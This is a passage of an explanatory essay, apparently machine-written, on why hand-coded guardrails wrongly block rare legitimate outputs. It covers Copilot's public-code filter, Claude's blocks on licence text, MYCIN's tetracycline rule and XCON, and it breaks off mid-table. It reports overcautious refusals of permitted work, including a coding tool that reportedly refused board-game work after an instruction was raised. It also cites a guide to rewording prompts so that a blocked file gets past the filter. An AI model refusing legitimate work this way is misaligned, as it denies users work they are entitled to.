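# Why hand-coded output guardrails fail on rare legitimate cases

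## What an output rule does, and why its average error hides rare cases

An output guardrail is a check that can stop an AI system's output or action before it takes effect. Many guardrails are hand-coded rules. People write out the full condition as a word list, a text pattern or an if-then test, and software applies it the same way every time. Companies use such rules to check what neural networks produce in coding assistants, chatbots and automated agents. The rules stop many outputs that should be stopped, but they also block some valid, unusual ones, and a rule can do this while its overall error rate stays low.

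A programmer posting as showpune (2024) reported one such case in *Response got filtered when tried to change a pom.xml*. The programmer was using GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, to make an ordinary change to a pom.xml, the file in which many Java projects list the libraries they need. The change was to replace the libraries for Amazon's file storage with those for Microsoft's. Copilot displayed an error message instead of its answer, and the maintainers filed the complaint under their label for public-code blocking.

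### From the network to the user

The filter behind that label is meant to keep Copilot from repeating other people's published code unnoticed. After the neural network proposes some text, but before the text appears, the filter checks it and the surrounding code, about 150 characters, against an index of all the public code on GitHub. According to GitHub (2023), the filter has 10 to 20 milliseconds to do this. If it finds no match, the programmer sees the suggestion. If it finds a match and the setting is on "block", the programmer sees nothing, except in the chat window, where a notice may appear. Visual Studio Magazine's *Visual Studio Dev Vexed by Copilots Obtuse Responsible AI Refusal* (2024) quotes the notice as "the response matched public code so it was blocked".

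A pom.xml would trip this filter because files of this type open with the same format declaration, which alone runs past 150 characters, and must name libraries exactly as their publishers do. A correct answer will therefore look like thousands of published files. The filter tests for resemblance as a proxy for what its makers care about, uncredited or unlicensed copying, but a build file can resemble published ones without any such copying.

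*Disabled “Suggestions Matching Public Code”*, a guide to prompting Copilot when it is set to block suggestions that match public code, lists "Generate a pom.xml for this workspace" as a bad prompt. It also lists the same request with "without using public code" added. It recommends asking for the file without its dependency and build sections, and then asking for the dependency section separately. The programmer may well end up with the same file.

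A guardrail can release an output, reject it or abstain. Rejecting blocks the output as unacceptable and ends the matter. Abstaining leaves open whether the output is acceptable, and the guardrail instead asks the user, attaches a warning, passes the case to a reviewer or uses a fallback. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a proposed checking layer for the actions of AI agents, has four verdicts (allow, warn, block and escalate), of which warning and escalating are both abstentions. A rejection that the person affected cannot override is a hard stop. The programmer showpune seems to have met one, since by their account an organisation controlled the setting. A warning that the user can override is a soft stop. Microsoft's *Introducing Code Referencing for GitHub Copilot Completions in Visual Studio* (2025) describes a change from a hard stop to a soft one. The editor used to block matching completions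 automatically, and individual subscribers can now choose to let them through, with the licence type and a link to the original.

### Written conditions and trained filters

Copilot's match filter counts as hand-coded because people specified the test and its consequence, and the same text checked against the same index gives the same result. NYU's *Banned* describes an even simpler rule in the same product, a list of 1,170 forbidden words. Developers of a learned filter train a model on examples instead of writing the condition down. The model scores each request or output, and the system blocks whatever scores above a threshold.

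In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call the two kinds symbolic and neural guardrails. They distinguish them by whether an engineer can prove that a certain act will never get through. A written condition allows such a proof, while a trained model only makes the act less likely.

Yang is more interested in what each kind can tell apart. Some dangerous actions, such as the command that deletes an entire file system, have a fixed signature that a pattern can catch. Others look just like harmless ones. A command that sends stolen data to an attacker has the same form as one that sends routine usage data to a monitoring service, so a pattern that blocks the theft also blocks the routine report. To see whether more effort would help, Yang wrote an additional pack of rules and tested it on actions that had not been used to write it. Overall accuracy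 rose from 48% to 56%, but it did not improve in the categories where harmful and harmless actions look alike. Language models acting as judges scored about 84%. The test set was curated rather than drawn from live traffic, and it consisted mainly of look-alike attacks, which favors the judges. Still, the lack of improvement in the look-alike categories is what one would expect if the form of the rule is the obstacle.

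It can be hard for users to tell which kind of check has blocked an output. Several programmers have asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to add a standard open-source licence to a project and received the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy". In *Claude claims the AGPLv3 license violates it's content policy*, freedomben reports getting it on three projects. That licence, the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007), permits verbatim copies of its text but forbids changes, so no rewording could have satisfied both the filter and the licence. Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* explains that such blocks generally come from efforts to stop Claude reproducing existing material, and acknowledges that they also affect people who aren't trying to make it do so. It does not specify whether a rule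 or a trained model does the blocking. In *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license*, mccoyb found that Claude could write a sister licence once the prompt contained the whole text, which would be odd if the filter simply compared the output with a list. In the forum thread *How to turn this off?*, a user with the same problem asked for a warning instead of a block, in other words for abstention.

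Instructions in a model's prompt differ from coded rules, even when they are worded like them. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports a complaint from a developer who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. By the developer's account, Anthropic's coding tool began to receive an instruction against reproducing games around 27 October 2026; Anthropic has announced no such change. The tool continued the work at first and refused only after the developer asked whether the instruction applied to the work. A coded rule would have blocked the first attempt and every later one, which would have been no better for the developer but much easier to find and report.

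### What a flag is worth

A guardrail can make two kinds of mistakes. It can block a legitimate output or request, which is a false rejection, or let a bad output through, which is a miss. How often a flag is right depends on both error rates and on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are bad.

Suppose 0.1% of 1,000,000 outputs are bad, and a rule catches 95% of the bad ones but wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones.

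| | Outputs | Flagged | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Good | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 | 989,060 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are right, about 8.7%. The rule discards ten or eleven good outputs for each bad one it stops, even though "95% detection, 1% false alarms" sounds respectable. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false rejection rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). If 10% of the outputs were bad, 91% of the same rule's flags would be right. At a base rate of 0.1%, the false rejection rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095% for half the flags to be right. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false rejection.

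In a similar real case from its own early research, GitHub (2021) examined 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had made to nearly 300 employees, looking for passages recited from its training data. An automatic filter kept any suggestion that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with that data, counting brackets and punctuation marks as words. This left 473 suggestions, roughly one in a thousand. An engineer reviewed them and set aside repeats of the same case, long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, and code that nearly anyone would write the same way, which left 41 distinct recitations. GitHub estimated that roughly 17% of the suggestions the filter kept would be real recitations. The engineer checked only those suggestions, so the study gives no rate for recitations the filter missed. GitHub proposed telling users where a passage came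 from so that they could choose whether to credit the source or drop the code.

The same arithmetic applies to learned filters. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation models, Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged 4.8% of acceptable items and missed 34.5% of bad ones, while WildGuard 7B wrongly flagged 13.1% and missed 10.9%. With Llama Guard's rates, the example above would produce 655 correct flags and about 48,000 wrong ones. This is only an illustration, because benchmark rates may not hold in ordinary traffic. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guardrail adapted to a local language setting, reports the false positive rate because false positives in deployment had hurt users' experience and raised maintenance costs.

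### A group inside the average

The 1% false rejection rate in the example is an average over 999,000 good outputs. Suppose 9,990 of them, or 1%, are build files. A rule that blocks every build file and no other good output has a false rejection rate of 1%, and so does a rule that blocks one good output in a hundred at random. Someone blocked by the random rule can usually succeed by trying again, but someone who needs a build file under the first rule will fail every time.

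The overall error rate is the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of good outputs multiplied by the error rate within it. With an overall rate of 1%, a group that makes up 1% of good outputs or less could have an error rate of 100%. The limit for larger groups is loose, since a group with a 5% share could still have an error rate of 20%.

Copilot's matches are unevenly distributed in this way. They occur in less than 1% of suggestions overall, but GitHub found that they almost never occur in an existing application with plenty of surrounding code, and occur far more often in an empty or nearly empty file. Microsoft adds that the rate is higher for people who work in open-source repositories. Not every match is a false rejection, but a person who starts many small projects will meet the filter much more often than the published average suggests. "Rare" here means a small share of all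 outputs, and such an output can still be routine for some users, such as a Java programmer who may edit a pom.xml every week.

Ordinary testing will often miss a rare kind of legitimate output that a rule always blocks. If that kind makes up one in a thousand legitimate outputs, a random test set of 1,000 legitimate outputs will contain one example on average, and has about a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the rule can get a perfect score on legitimate outputs even though it blocks that kind every time.

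Trained models have a related problem, which Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) named hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. The data contain unrecognised subsets, and good average results conceal poor ones on a subset. They measured performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Features of the affected subsets included low prevalence, poor labels and subtle visual signs. Their evidence concerns image classifiers, and only the arithmetic of the average carries over to hand-coded rules, but the practical difficulty looks similar. The usual check splits results by recorded attributes, such as a patient's age or sex, and *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) compares this with software that searches for the subgroups itself. An operator who sorts blocked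 outputs by country and customer will not notice that they are all build files unless the log also includes file type.

### How rules add up

Products rarely rely on a single rule. Suppose a company runs fifty, each of which wrongly blocks 0.1% of good outputs, and their errors are independent. A good output passes all fifty with probability 0.999^50, or about 0.951, so together the rules block about 4.9% of good outputs, or some 48,700 in the example. Yet each rule's author can truthfully report that the rule passes 99.9% of good outputs. The chance of a wrongful block grows quickly in tasks with many steps. If a task needs twenty good outputs in a row, and errors are also independent across outputs, the chance that the rules block at least one is about 63%.

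This calculation assumes that the rules err independently, but the total depends on how much their errors overlap. It would be 0.1% if all fifty rules wrongly blocked the same outputs, and 5% if no two wrongly blocked the same one. Real sets of rules presumably fall between these, because an output that is odd in one respect tends to be odd in others. For example, an unusually long surname can exceed a length limit and also fail a spelling pattern. Overlap keeps the total down, but it concentrates the harm on fewer outputs and makes it harder to undo, since relaxing one rule doesn't help an output that three others still block.

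### Why people still write them

Hand-coded rules are still useful. Yang argues that they have a ceiling, but also calls them "fast, cheap, auditable" and precise on the threats they were written to catch. A reviewer can read a rule and predict what it will do. When a rule wrongly blocks something, the same input will reproduce the fault, and a programmer can find the responsible line and change it. Rules can also enforce many requirements. Hong and colleagues analysed the security and safety requirements in three sets of tests for AI agents and found that 74% were enforceable by symbolic means, and 95% of those needed only simple, low-cost checks.

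Above all, a rule can guarantee that a specified act does not happen, which matters most where an AI agent could do something irreversible. The guarantee covers only what the rule specifies. Copilot's filter can block every suggestion that matches its index, but it can miss suggestions that copy code the index lacks. According to GitHub's documentation, the index excludes private repositories and all code outside GitHub, and the company refreshes it only every few months.

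Even this limited promise has commercial value, because a contract can refer to it. GitHub offers its business customers an indemnity, taking on legal responsibility if someone challenges a Copilot suggestion as infringing. According to the training page *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code*, the indemnity applies only if the customer has set matching public code to "blocked". This setting gives the organisation legal protection, but a programmer editing a build file has to deal with any false rejection.

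## MYCIN and the drug rule that did not record its reason

People who write a rule usually have a purpose in mind, but the software receives only the condition. A well-documented example comes from MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics. Its makers wrote its medical knowledge as if-then rules and published detailed studies of how the rules behaved, though MYCIN contained no neural network and could not overrule a doctor. One member of the team, William Clancey, discussed a single rule about children repeatedly over almost two decades.

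### How MYCIN reached its advice

Doctors often have to treat a serious infection before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN was a program that suggested treatments at that point, at first for blood infections and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The doctor typed answers to its questions, and it printed a list of likely organisms with a drug and a dose. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) reproduces a consultation about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. MYCIN listed four possible organisms and recommended ten days of gentamicin, which covers all four.

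The program had about 500 rules. One of them identifies an organism as *Bacteroides*, with a certainty factor of 0.6, if it is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen. A certainty factor is a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that expresses how strongly the program should hold a conclusion. Certainty factors are not probabilities, although van Melle describes them as informally based on probability theory. When a rule's conditions were uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the lowest of the conditions' factors. If the doctor was sure of the stain and the shape but gave only 0.7 to the finding about oxygen, the conclusion would get a factor of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

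MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify the organism, it collected every rule with a conclusion about identity and checked each rule's conditions. If a condition depended on a fact it did not have, it looked for other rules that could supply the fact and asked the doctor if those failed.

If the doctor answered "unknown", MYCIN ignored the rule that needed the fact and continued with the remaining evidence. It did not treat the fact as false. A few rules applied only when a fact was unknown. For example, if nobody knew the staining result for a round bacterium, MYCIN assumed the more probable one.

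Ignoring a rule that only adds evidence does little harm, but ignoring one that forbids something is riskier because it leaves the forbidden option open. On this principle, a doctor who could not give a child's age would disable any age limit on a drug.

### The tetracycline rule

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) examines a MYCIN rule about the antibiotic tetracycline: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Clancey sets out the reasoning behind the rule in steps. The drug binds to the minerals in a young child's growing bones, and the teeth discolour permanently. This is an undesirable change in the body, so the doctor should not give the drug. MYCIN recorded the child's age and the prohibition but none of the steps between them.

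Clancey found the gap while trying to reuse MYCIN's rules in a program for teaching medical students. A doctor who typed "why" in reply to one of MYCIN's questions saw the rule that needed the answer, and a second "why" showed the rule that needed the first one's result. But MYCIN could show only rules. It could not give a student any reason for the tetracycline rule, because nobody had entered one.

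The missing reason also matters for patients. Clancey points out that someone who knows the basis of a rule can tell when not to apply it. Tetracycline will not kill a child and the infection might, so a doctor may have to accept the stained teeth and prescribe the drug. To make that decision, a program would need to represent the harm the rule prevents, how bad that harm is, the harm the drug would prevent, and whether another drug would work as well. The rule contains only an age and the name of a drug, so it gives the same result for a seven-year-old with a mild infection as for one with a deadly infection that only tetracycline can stop.

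When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively, so it would be unfair to call the omission careless. The steps between condition and conclusion are usually the same from one patient to the next, and a busy expert gains nothing by going through them each time. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the book version of Clancey's analysis, describes such rules as "evolved patterns of reasoning that cope with the demands of ordinary problems". Hand-coded rules fail on rare legitimate cases largely because the people who write them leave out whatever stays constant in ordinary cases, and a case can be rare because one of those things has changed.

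In Clancey's second example, the constant was geography. People normally caught a certain fungal meningitis by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley, but it appeared in San Francisco Bay Area patients who had not been there. Freak winds had carried the organism to them. A specialist could work this out because the disease was spreading by its usual mechanism, but a rule linking it to travel would have counted against the correct diagnosis.

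In a sense, MYCIN's certainty factors captured some of the missing reasons. Clancey found that the factors in its causal rules mixed two judgments, how probable a diagnosis was and how serious it would be to overlook it. But once an expert had merged the two into one number, the program could not separate them. Adjusting the numbers would not have helped much either, because the content of the rules mattered more. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, an account of how the team tested MYCIN, Clancey and a colleague varied the factors over a wide range and the program's decisions hardly changed.

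One remedy is to write the reason into the rule as further conditions, but this has drawbacks. Looking back a decade later, Clancey (1993) warned in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that someone has to represent every condition that becomes explicit, the program has to check it each time, and the rule will no longer apply in some situations where it might have been relevant. By then Clancey had also stopped thinking of a justification as an objective proof that a rule is correct, and saw more use in recording a design rationale, an account of how an earlier version had fallen short in use. Such a record would help the person handling a complaint about the rule decide whether to change it, though it would not enable a program to make exceptions by itself.

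### The same caution in practice

Clancey's child with a dangerous infection was hypothetical, but doctors see a close equivalent in Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne bacterial disease. *Clinical Care of Rocky Mountain Spotted Fever*, the current guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, recommends doxycycline, a tetracycline, for patients of all ages, including children under 8. It warns that patients who receive other antibiotics have a higher risk of death.

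Treatment also has to start quickly. CDC puts the death rate among untreated patients at more than 20%, with a median of eight days from first symptoms to death, and doxycycline works best within the first five days. The disease starts with fever and headache, like many others, and no rapid test exists, so a doctor has to prescribe the drug on suspicion.

The caution about teeth began with older tetracyclines. CDC's *Misperceptions Keep Kids from Getting Lifesaving Treatment for Tickborne Diseases* (2015) cites studies in which these drugs caused staining or other tooth problems in 23% to 92% of the children who took them. Since 1970 the whole class has carried a warning against use in children under 8. The class includes doxycycline, which came onto the market in 1967 and binds less readily to calcium. *The end of a dogma*, an article on using doxycycline against malaria, notes that it was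 given the same list of side effects as the older drugs. The warning covered the whole class even though the reason for it depended on how readily a drug binds to calcium, which varies within the class.

In *Self-Reported Treatment Practices by Healthcare Providers Could Lead to Death*, Zientek, Dahlgren and colleagues (2014) used a 2012 national web survey to study how clinicians treat the disease. They analysed answers from 1,503 family doctors, internists, pediatricians and nurse practitioners, who named their first choice of antibiotic for two age groups. Doxycycline, the correct choice, was picked by 80% for patients aged 8 and over but by 35% for younger children. Pediatricians did better than the rest, but their share also fell, from 93% to 51%. The American Academy of Pediatrics had recommended doxycycline for children of any age since 1997.

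Only 52% of those invited to the survey responded. Zientek and colleagues recorded stated choices rather than actual prescriptions, and they did not ask for reasons. Fear of staining is the most likely explanation for a drop at exactly the age on the label, but they could not confirm it. They also could not show that the choices led to deaths. Children under 10 make up less than 6% of US cases but 22% of deaths, according to CDC, and late diagnosis could explain part of the difference.

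*Predictors of Fatal Outcomes among Pediatric Patients Hospitalized* provides some evidence on delay, from children hospitalized with the disease in Sonora, Mexico, between 2004 and 2024. Of the 276 who started doxycycline early, within about five days, 40 died (14%), compared with 50 of the 214 who started later (23%). Nine of the ten who never received it died, although some may have arrived too ill for any treatment to begin. These figures are observational, and children who come late differ in other ways from children who come early.

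Unlike MYCIN's rule, the printed warning contained an exception. According to Zientek and colleagues, the label advised against doxycycline for children under 8 unless no other antibiotic would be effective. Spotted fever meets that condition, but the label did not directly mention this, so doctors had to know it themselves. Many seem to have remembered the age limit but not the exception. A coded rule with the same wording would have the same weakness, because someone would still have to tell the program which diseases leave no alternative.

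In *No Visible Dental Staining in Children Treated with Doxycycline*, Todd, Dahlgren and colleagues (2015) tested whether short courses of doxycycline stain teeth. They studied children on an American Indian reservation where Rocky Mountain spotted fever is common. Fifty-eight had taken doxycycline before the age of 8, an average of 1.8 courses each, and 213 had never taken it. Dentists who did not know which children had received the drug examined their permanent teeth and measured the colour with an instrument. They found no tetracycline-like staining in any of the 58, and no significant difference between the groups in tooth shade or enamel defects.

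Because the study included only 58 children, its result is compatible with a true staining rate of up to 5%. The result also applies only to short courses. Later reviews also found little or no staining. *Dental safety of short-term doxycycline use in children under 8 years* (2025) found one case of discolouration among 162 treated children, in a premature infant less than two months old. *Risk of Permanent Dental Staining Following Exposure to Newer-Generation Tetracycline Derivatives* (2026) covers four studies of doxycycline. Three found no staining. In the fourth, parents reported two cases by telephone, but no clinician confirmed them.

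With these figures, a doctor can weigh the risks, which MYCIN could not do. Suppose a feverish six-year-old has a 5% chance of having spotted fever. If one in five untreated patients dies, withholding doxycycline carries about a 1% risk of death. Giving it carries a risk of stained teeth between zero and 5%, probably near the low end. Most people would give the drug even if the risk of staining were 5%. The age rule can go wrong in two ways here. The danger from the disease outweighs the danger to the teeth, as in Clancey's example, and this drug may pose almost no danger to teeth. Only someone who knows that the rule is meant to protect teeth would think to check the second point.

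Doctors have been slow to follow the evidence. *Patient characteristics, treatment patterns, and outcomes of Rickettsial diseases* found that only half of insured US patients of all ages diagnosed with spotted fever or a related infection between 2005 and 2017 received a prescription for the recommended drug, doxycycline. There are signs of change in the treatment of Lyme disease. *Increased usage of doxycycline for young children with Lyme disease* reports that doctors at eight medical centres prescribed the drug increasingly often to children under 8 between 2015 and 2023.

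### Ten cases and eight judges

A program that checked prescriptions would need a standard for acceptable ones. The MYCIN team had the same problem when it tried to measure how good MYCIN's advice was. In two early studies, specialists approved of about 75% of the advice, which disappointed the team. But the specialists knew they were judging a computer, and nobody knew what score a human expert would get.

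In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) ran a blinded comparison. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN prescribed for each case, as did five faculty specialists at Stanford, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. The treatment each patient had actually received served as the tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions in random order, without knowing that a program had written some of them. They marked each as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The first two marks counted as approval.

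| Prescriber | Approving ratings, out of 80 | Cases with majority approval, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 |
| Faculty specialists (mean of five) | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

MYCIN ranked first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The evaluation used only ten cases, and Yu and colleagues expected that more routine cases would have produced more agreement.

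The evaluators' disagreement is more informative than the ranking for someone building a checker. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as had four of the eight evaluators. The other four wanted to add a second antibiotic, chloramphenicol, until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated penicillin alone as not acceptable. A checker that passed only the treatment one half of the panel preferred would reject the other half's answer, and more testing against its own standard would not reveal a fault.

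This split was unusually even, but the evaluators often disagreed. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that two randomly chosen evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, neither approval nor disapproval reached a two-thirds majority. The evaluators' own treatments received an average approval of about 70% from their colleagues. If one of these specialists had been able to block prescriptions, they would on average have stopped about three in ten written by a fellow specialist. The team had wanted 90% approval before releasing MYCIN for clinical use, but concluded that this had probably been unrealistic.

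Individual evaluators were also inconsistent in 22 instances, giving different ratings to the same drugs for the same patient, perhaps because the doses differed. A coded rule would at least have rated them the same.

Rules also did well on one kind of rare case. Human prescribers chose a treatment that failed to cover a treatable organism seven times, five of them in a single case of tuberculous meningitis, while MYCIN never did. Yu and colleagues observe that a rare disease stays in the program's rules once somebody has added it. Rules have difficulty with the cases that nobody has added.

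### Cholera, and the doctor who reads the advice

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that programs like MYCIN are "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually fail to recognise their own limits. In his example, a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, and it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then because the diarrhoea was not treated.

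Elsewhere in the same lecture, McCarthy lists the kinds of things MYCIN could hold information about. They included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. So even if Clancey had added tooth staining as the reason for the tetracycline rule, the program could not have weighed it against the chance that the child might die.

With new organisms, MYCIN made the opposite error, a simple kind of false rejection in which its fixed vocabulary excluded valid input. Scientists understood the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease only after the program was complete, and MYCIN returned "unrecognized response" for unfamiliar names like this.

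McCarthy also defended the program on the grounds that a physician reading its advice will presumably know that the diarrhoea needs treatment and can look elsewhere for how to treat it. On this view, MYCIN does reasonably well as long as its user has common sense and understands what it leaves out. Experts he consulted disagreed about whether that was enough. Some would have let doctors buy the program if someone kept it up to date, while others thought it was nowhere near usable outside experiments because it could not detect when a case was outside its limits. McCarthy suspected that the second view came partly from programmers' habit of regarding users as idiots.

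The defence is persuasive for cholera, where any doctor would notice the gap, but weaker for tetracycline. A drug that the program has already ruled out does not appear in the advice, so the doctor has less to react to. The doctor may well have learned the same rule without its exception, and so not recognise the mistake. Most of the clinicians in the spotted fever survey would have found nothing odd in a recommendation that avoided doxycycline for a six-year-old.

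The tetracycline rule acts as a guardrail on MYCIN's output, since it can remove a drug from those the program could recommend before it prints its advice. It does not restrict the doctor, who can still prescribe any drug without having to dismiss a warning. Hospitals later put similar rules into the software doctors use to order drugs, where an alert may require an override. If such software applied the age limit to doxycycline too and allowed no override, the 35% of clinicians who knew the right treatment for a young child would be unable to order it.

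## XCON and the cost of keeping rules current

MYCIN never went into clinical use, so its developers did not have to keep its rules correct year after year. Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading American computer maker, had to do so for XCON, a program that worked out how to assemble the computers customers ordered. Digital's factories began using XCON, known to its developers as R1, regularly in January 1980. XCON produced configurations and did not filter another system's output, but its history is unusually well documented. Digital and its university partners recorded how many rules the unusual orders required and how much work it took to maintain those rules.

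### General rules and special cases

Digital let customers choose from about 420 components for its VAX-11/780 computer. A typical machine contained about 90, and most orders were one of a kind. Some orders combined incompatible components or left out a necessary one. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984), employees called technical editors used to find these faults and write the assembly instructions. R1 was the fourth attempt to automate the job, and the first three had used conventional programming (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, *Expert Systems*, 1986). John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1, which read an order, added any missing components and printed diagrams for the technicians.

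Like MYCIN, R1 consisted of if-then rules, but it worked forwards from the facts instead of backwards from a goal. It kept a list of facts about the order and the partly configured machine. On each cycle it found every rule whose conditions matched those facts, chose one and carried out its action. The action changed the facts, so other rules could match on the next cycle. An average order took about 1,000 cycles.

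*R1* (McDermott, 1980) gives some of the rules for power supplies. If a cabinet contains a module of any type and has space for that module's power supply, and a supply is available, the general rule is to put the supply in that space. If the module is an adaptor for a particular type of data connection and a certain voltage regulator is also available, a more specific rule is to install the supply and the regulator together.

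When the module is an adaptor and a regulator is available, both rules match. R1 then fires the rule that matches more facts, on the assumption that somebody wrote it for this situation. Logicians call this preference specificity. Because of it, the general rule does not have to mention adaptors.

This works only if the specific rule matches. If the order contained no spare regulator, only the general rule would match, and the technicians would install a supply without its regulator. McDermott needed another rule to add the missing regulator to the order. The case is realistic, since R1 added one of these regulators to a sample order in the report.

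### Exceptions that experts did not mention

McDermott started with two manuals and several days of instruction. Digital's experts tended to describe their work as "do this, unless that", so McDermott asked them for the usual actions and then pressed for the exceptions. They generally assured him that they had mentioned everything relevant. By April 1979 R1 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed from its mistakes on harder ones that it had about half the knowledge it needed.

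R1 had about 750 rules by the end of September. In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott remarks that R1 needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. Most of the knowledge about special situations emerged only when the experts saw R1's output and asked how it could have done such a thing. The missing conditions usually seemed obvious once someone had explained them. The experts had sworn that they had left nothing out for two subtasks, so McDermott wrote those subtasks as fixed procedures. The experts were wrong, and rules later replaced the procedures.

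McDermott suspected that experts struggle to recall the conditions on an action when given only the action. Clancey's physicians had similar trouble justifying rules they followed. If this is typical, someone who interviews experts before writing a guardrail will get a good account of ordinary cases but a poor one of exceptions. Showing the experts what the rule would block is likely to reveal more of the exceptions.

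Correcting a mistake was usually simple. McDermott found the rule responsible, asked the expert what to do instead and how to recognise the situation, then copied the rule and added a condition. Sometimes R1 lacked the information the new condition tested, so McDermott had to write more rules to obtain it. Side effects were rare and usually stayed within one subtask.

The corrections still made the program harder to read. In early 1980 McDermott and three colleagues spent about four person-months rewriting R1 in a newer version of its programming language. The rewritten program had about 500 rules and could do slightly more than the old one. Roughly half of the 300 rules they removed had become unnecessary for technical reasons, and they eliminated the rest by removing redundancy, simplifying the approach and replacing groups of narrow rules with general ones. McDermott thought that developers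 in such a field have to add knowledge piece by piece and can tidy it only once they have most of it.

### Fifty test orders and the months that followed

Digital tested R1 in October and November 1979. Six experts examined its configurations for the 50 most recent orders, spending eight hours on the first, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that human configurers did not work out. McDermott and a Digital engineer fixed the faults, and R1 then configured all 50 orders correctly. Over the next few months, experts checked more than 300 further configurations and found all but nine acceptable.

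Fifty orders are too few to reveal most rare problems. McDermott reported that across 20 sample orders, about a third of the rules fired every time and about a third never fired, so those orders could not have exposed faults in the rules that never fired.

From May to December 1980, staff at Digital's assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. An engineer looked into each one and found five causes, in roughly equal numbers:

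- a wrong description of a component in the database
- a wrong rule
- a missing rule
- an error in the order as someone had entered it
- a misunderstanding by the person reporting, when nothing was wrong

If each report concerned one order and had one cause, wrong or missing rules affected about 16% of orders and wrong component descriptions another 8%. R1 would then have configured about 76% correctly, although people at Digital had expected at least 90% soon after the test. McDermott attributes the errors to R1 having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. This does not fully explain why an earlier run of more than 300 orders had only nine failures, but conditions had also changed. By June the average order was considerably more complex, and during the year Digital extended R1 to all its US assembly plants and to a second model of computer.

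If the maintainers had added an exception for every report, about three in five of those changes would have been unnecessary. So someone had to investigate each report first, including those in which R1 had been right.

### Incomplete orders and project orders

In July 1980 a plant manager complained that R1 was less helpful than it could be because it completed incomplete orders. This shocked McDermott, since Digital had wanted the program largely for that purpose. About 20% of orders arrived incomplete. The plant normally assembled whatever it could from the listed components while asking the customer whether to add the missing ones or ship the leftover ones as spares. R1's diagrams included components that the customer had not yet agreed to, so the technicians could not build from them.

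McDermott and two colleagues changed R1 so that it configured such orders twice. On the first pass it added whatever was missing and recorded which ordered components needed the additions. On the second it set those components aside and configured the rest. This gave the plant a diagram it could use at once, and R1 did not have to determine whether the customer had forgotten something or wanted a spare. The change took less than a person-month and about 50 rules, and raised the average running time from about four minutes to five.

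In guardrail terms, R1 abstained on the doubtful components and used a fallback for the others. Rejecting these orders outright would have held up one order in five, even though most of their components may have been good. R1 had already handled some components this way. The sample order in McDermott's 1980 report included ten disk drives of one type and a controller that could support only eight. R1 configured eight drives, left out two, and listed a second controller as possibly forgotten.

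The same plant then asked for help with project orders, where a customer bought a large number of nearly identical machines. Digital usually knew nothing about how a customer would use a machine, so R1's rules assumed typical use. Project orders justified adapting the design to the customer's needs, and a group at Digital wrote guidelines for doing so, but R1 could not follow them. Typical use was a constant of the kind Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules, and project orders were unusual in that respect.

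To handle these orders, McDermott's group left the existing rules almost unchanged and added about 100 more. The new rules detected when a customer's special requirement became relevant, changed the facts to satisfy it, and let the ordinary rules continue. More validation of the earlier kind would probably not have revealed either problem, because the experts had judged whether each configuration was correct, while the manager wanted to know whether the plant could use it.

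### What maintenance cost and what it bought

These two changes, together with a new ability to plan room layouts and about 100 rules prompted by problem reports, brought R1 to about 850 rules by December 1980. Later totals come from Polit, from Bobrow and colleagues, and from Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), but their counting methods may differ.

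| Date | Rules (approximate) | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
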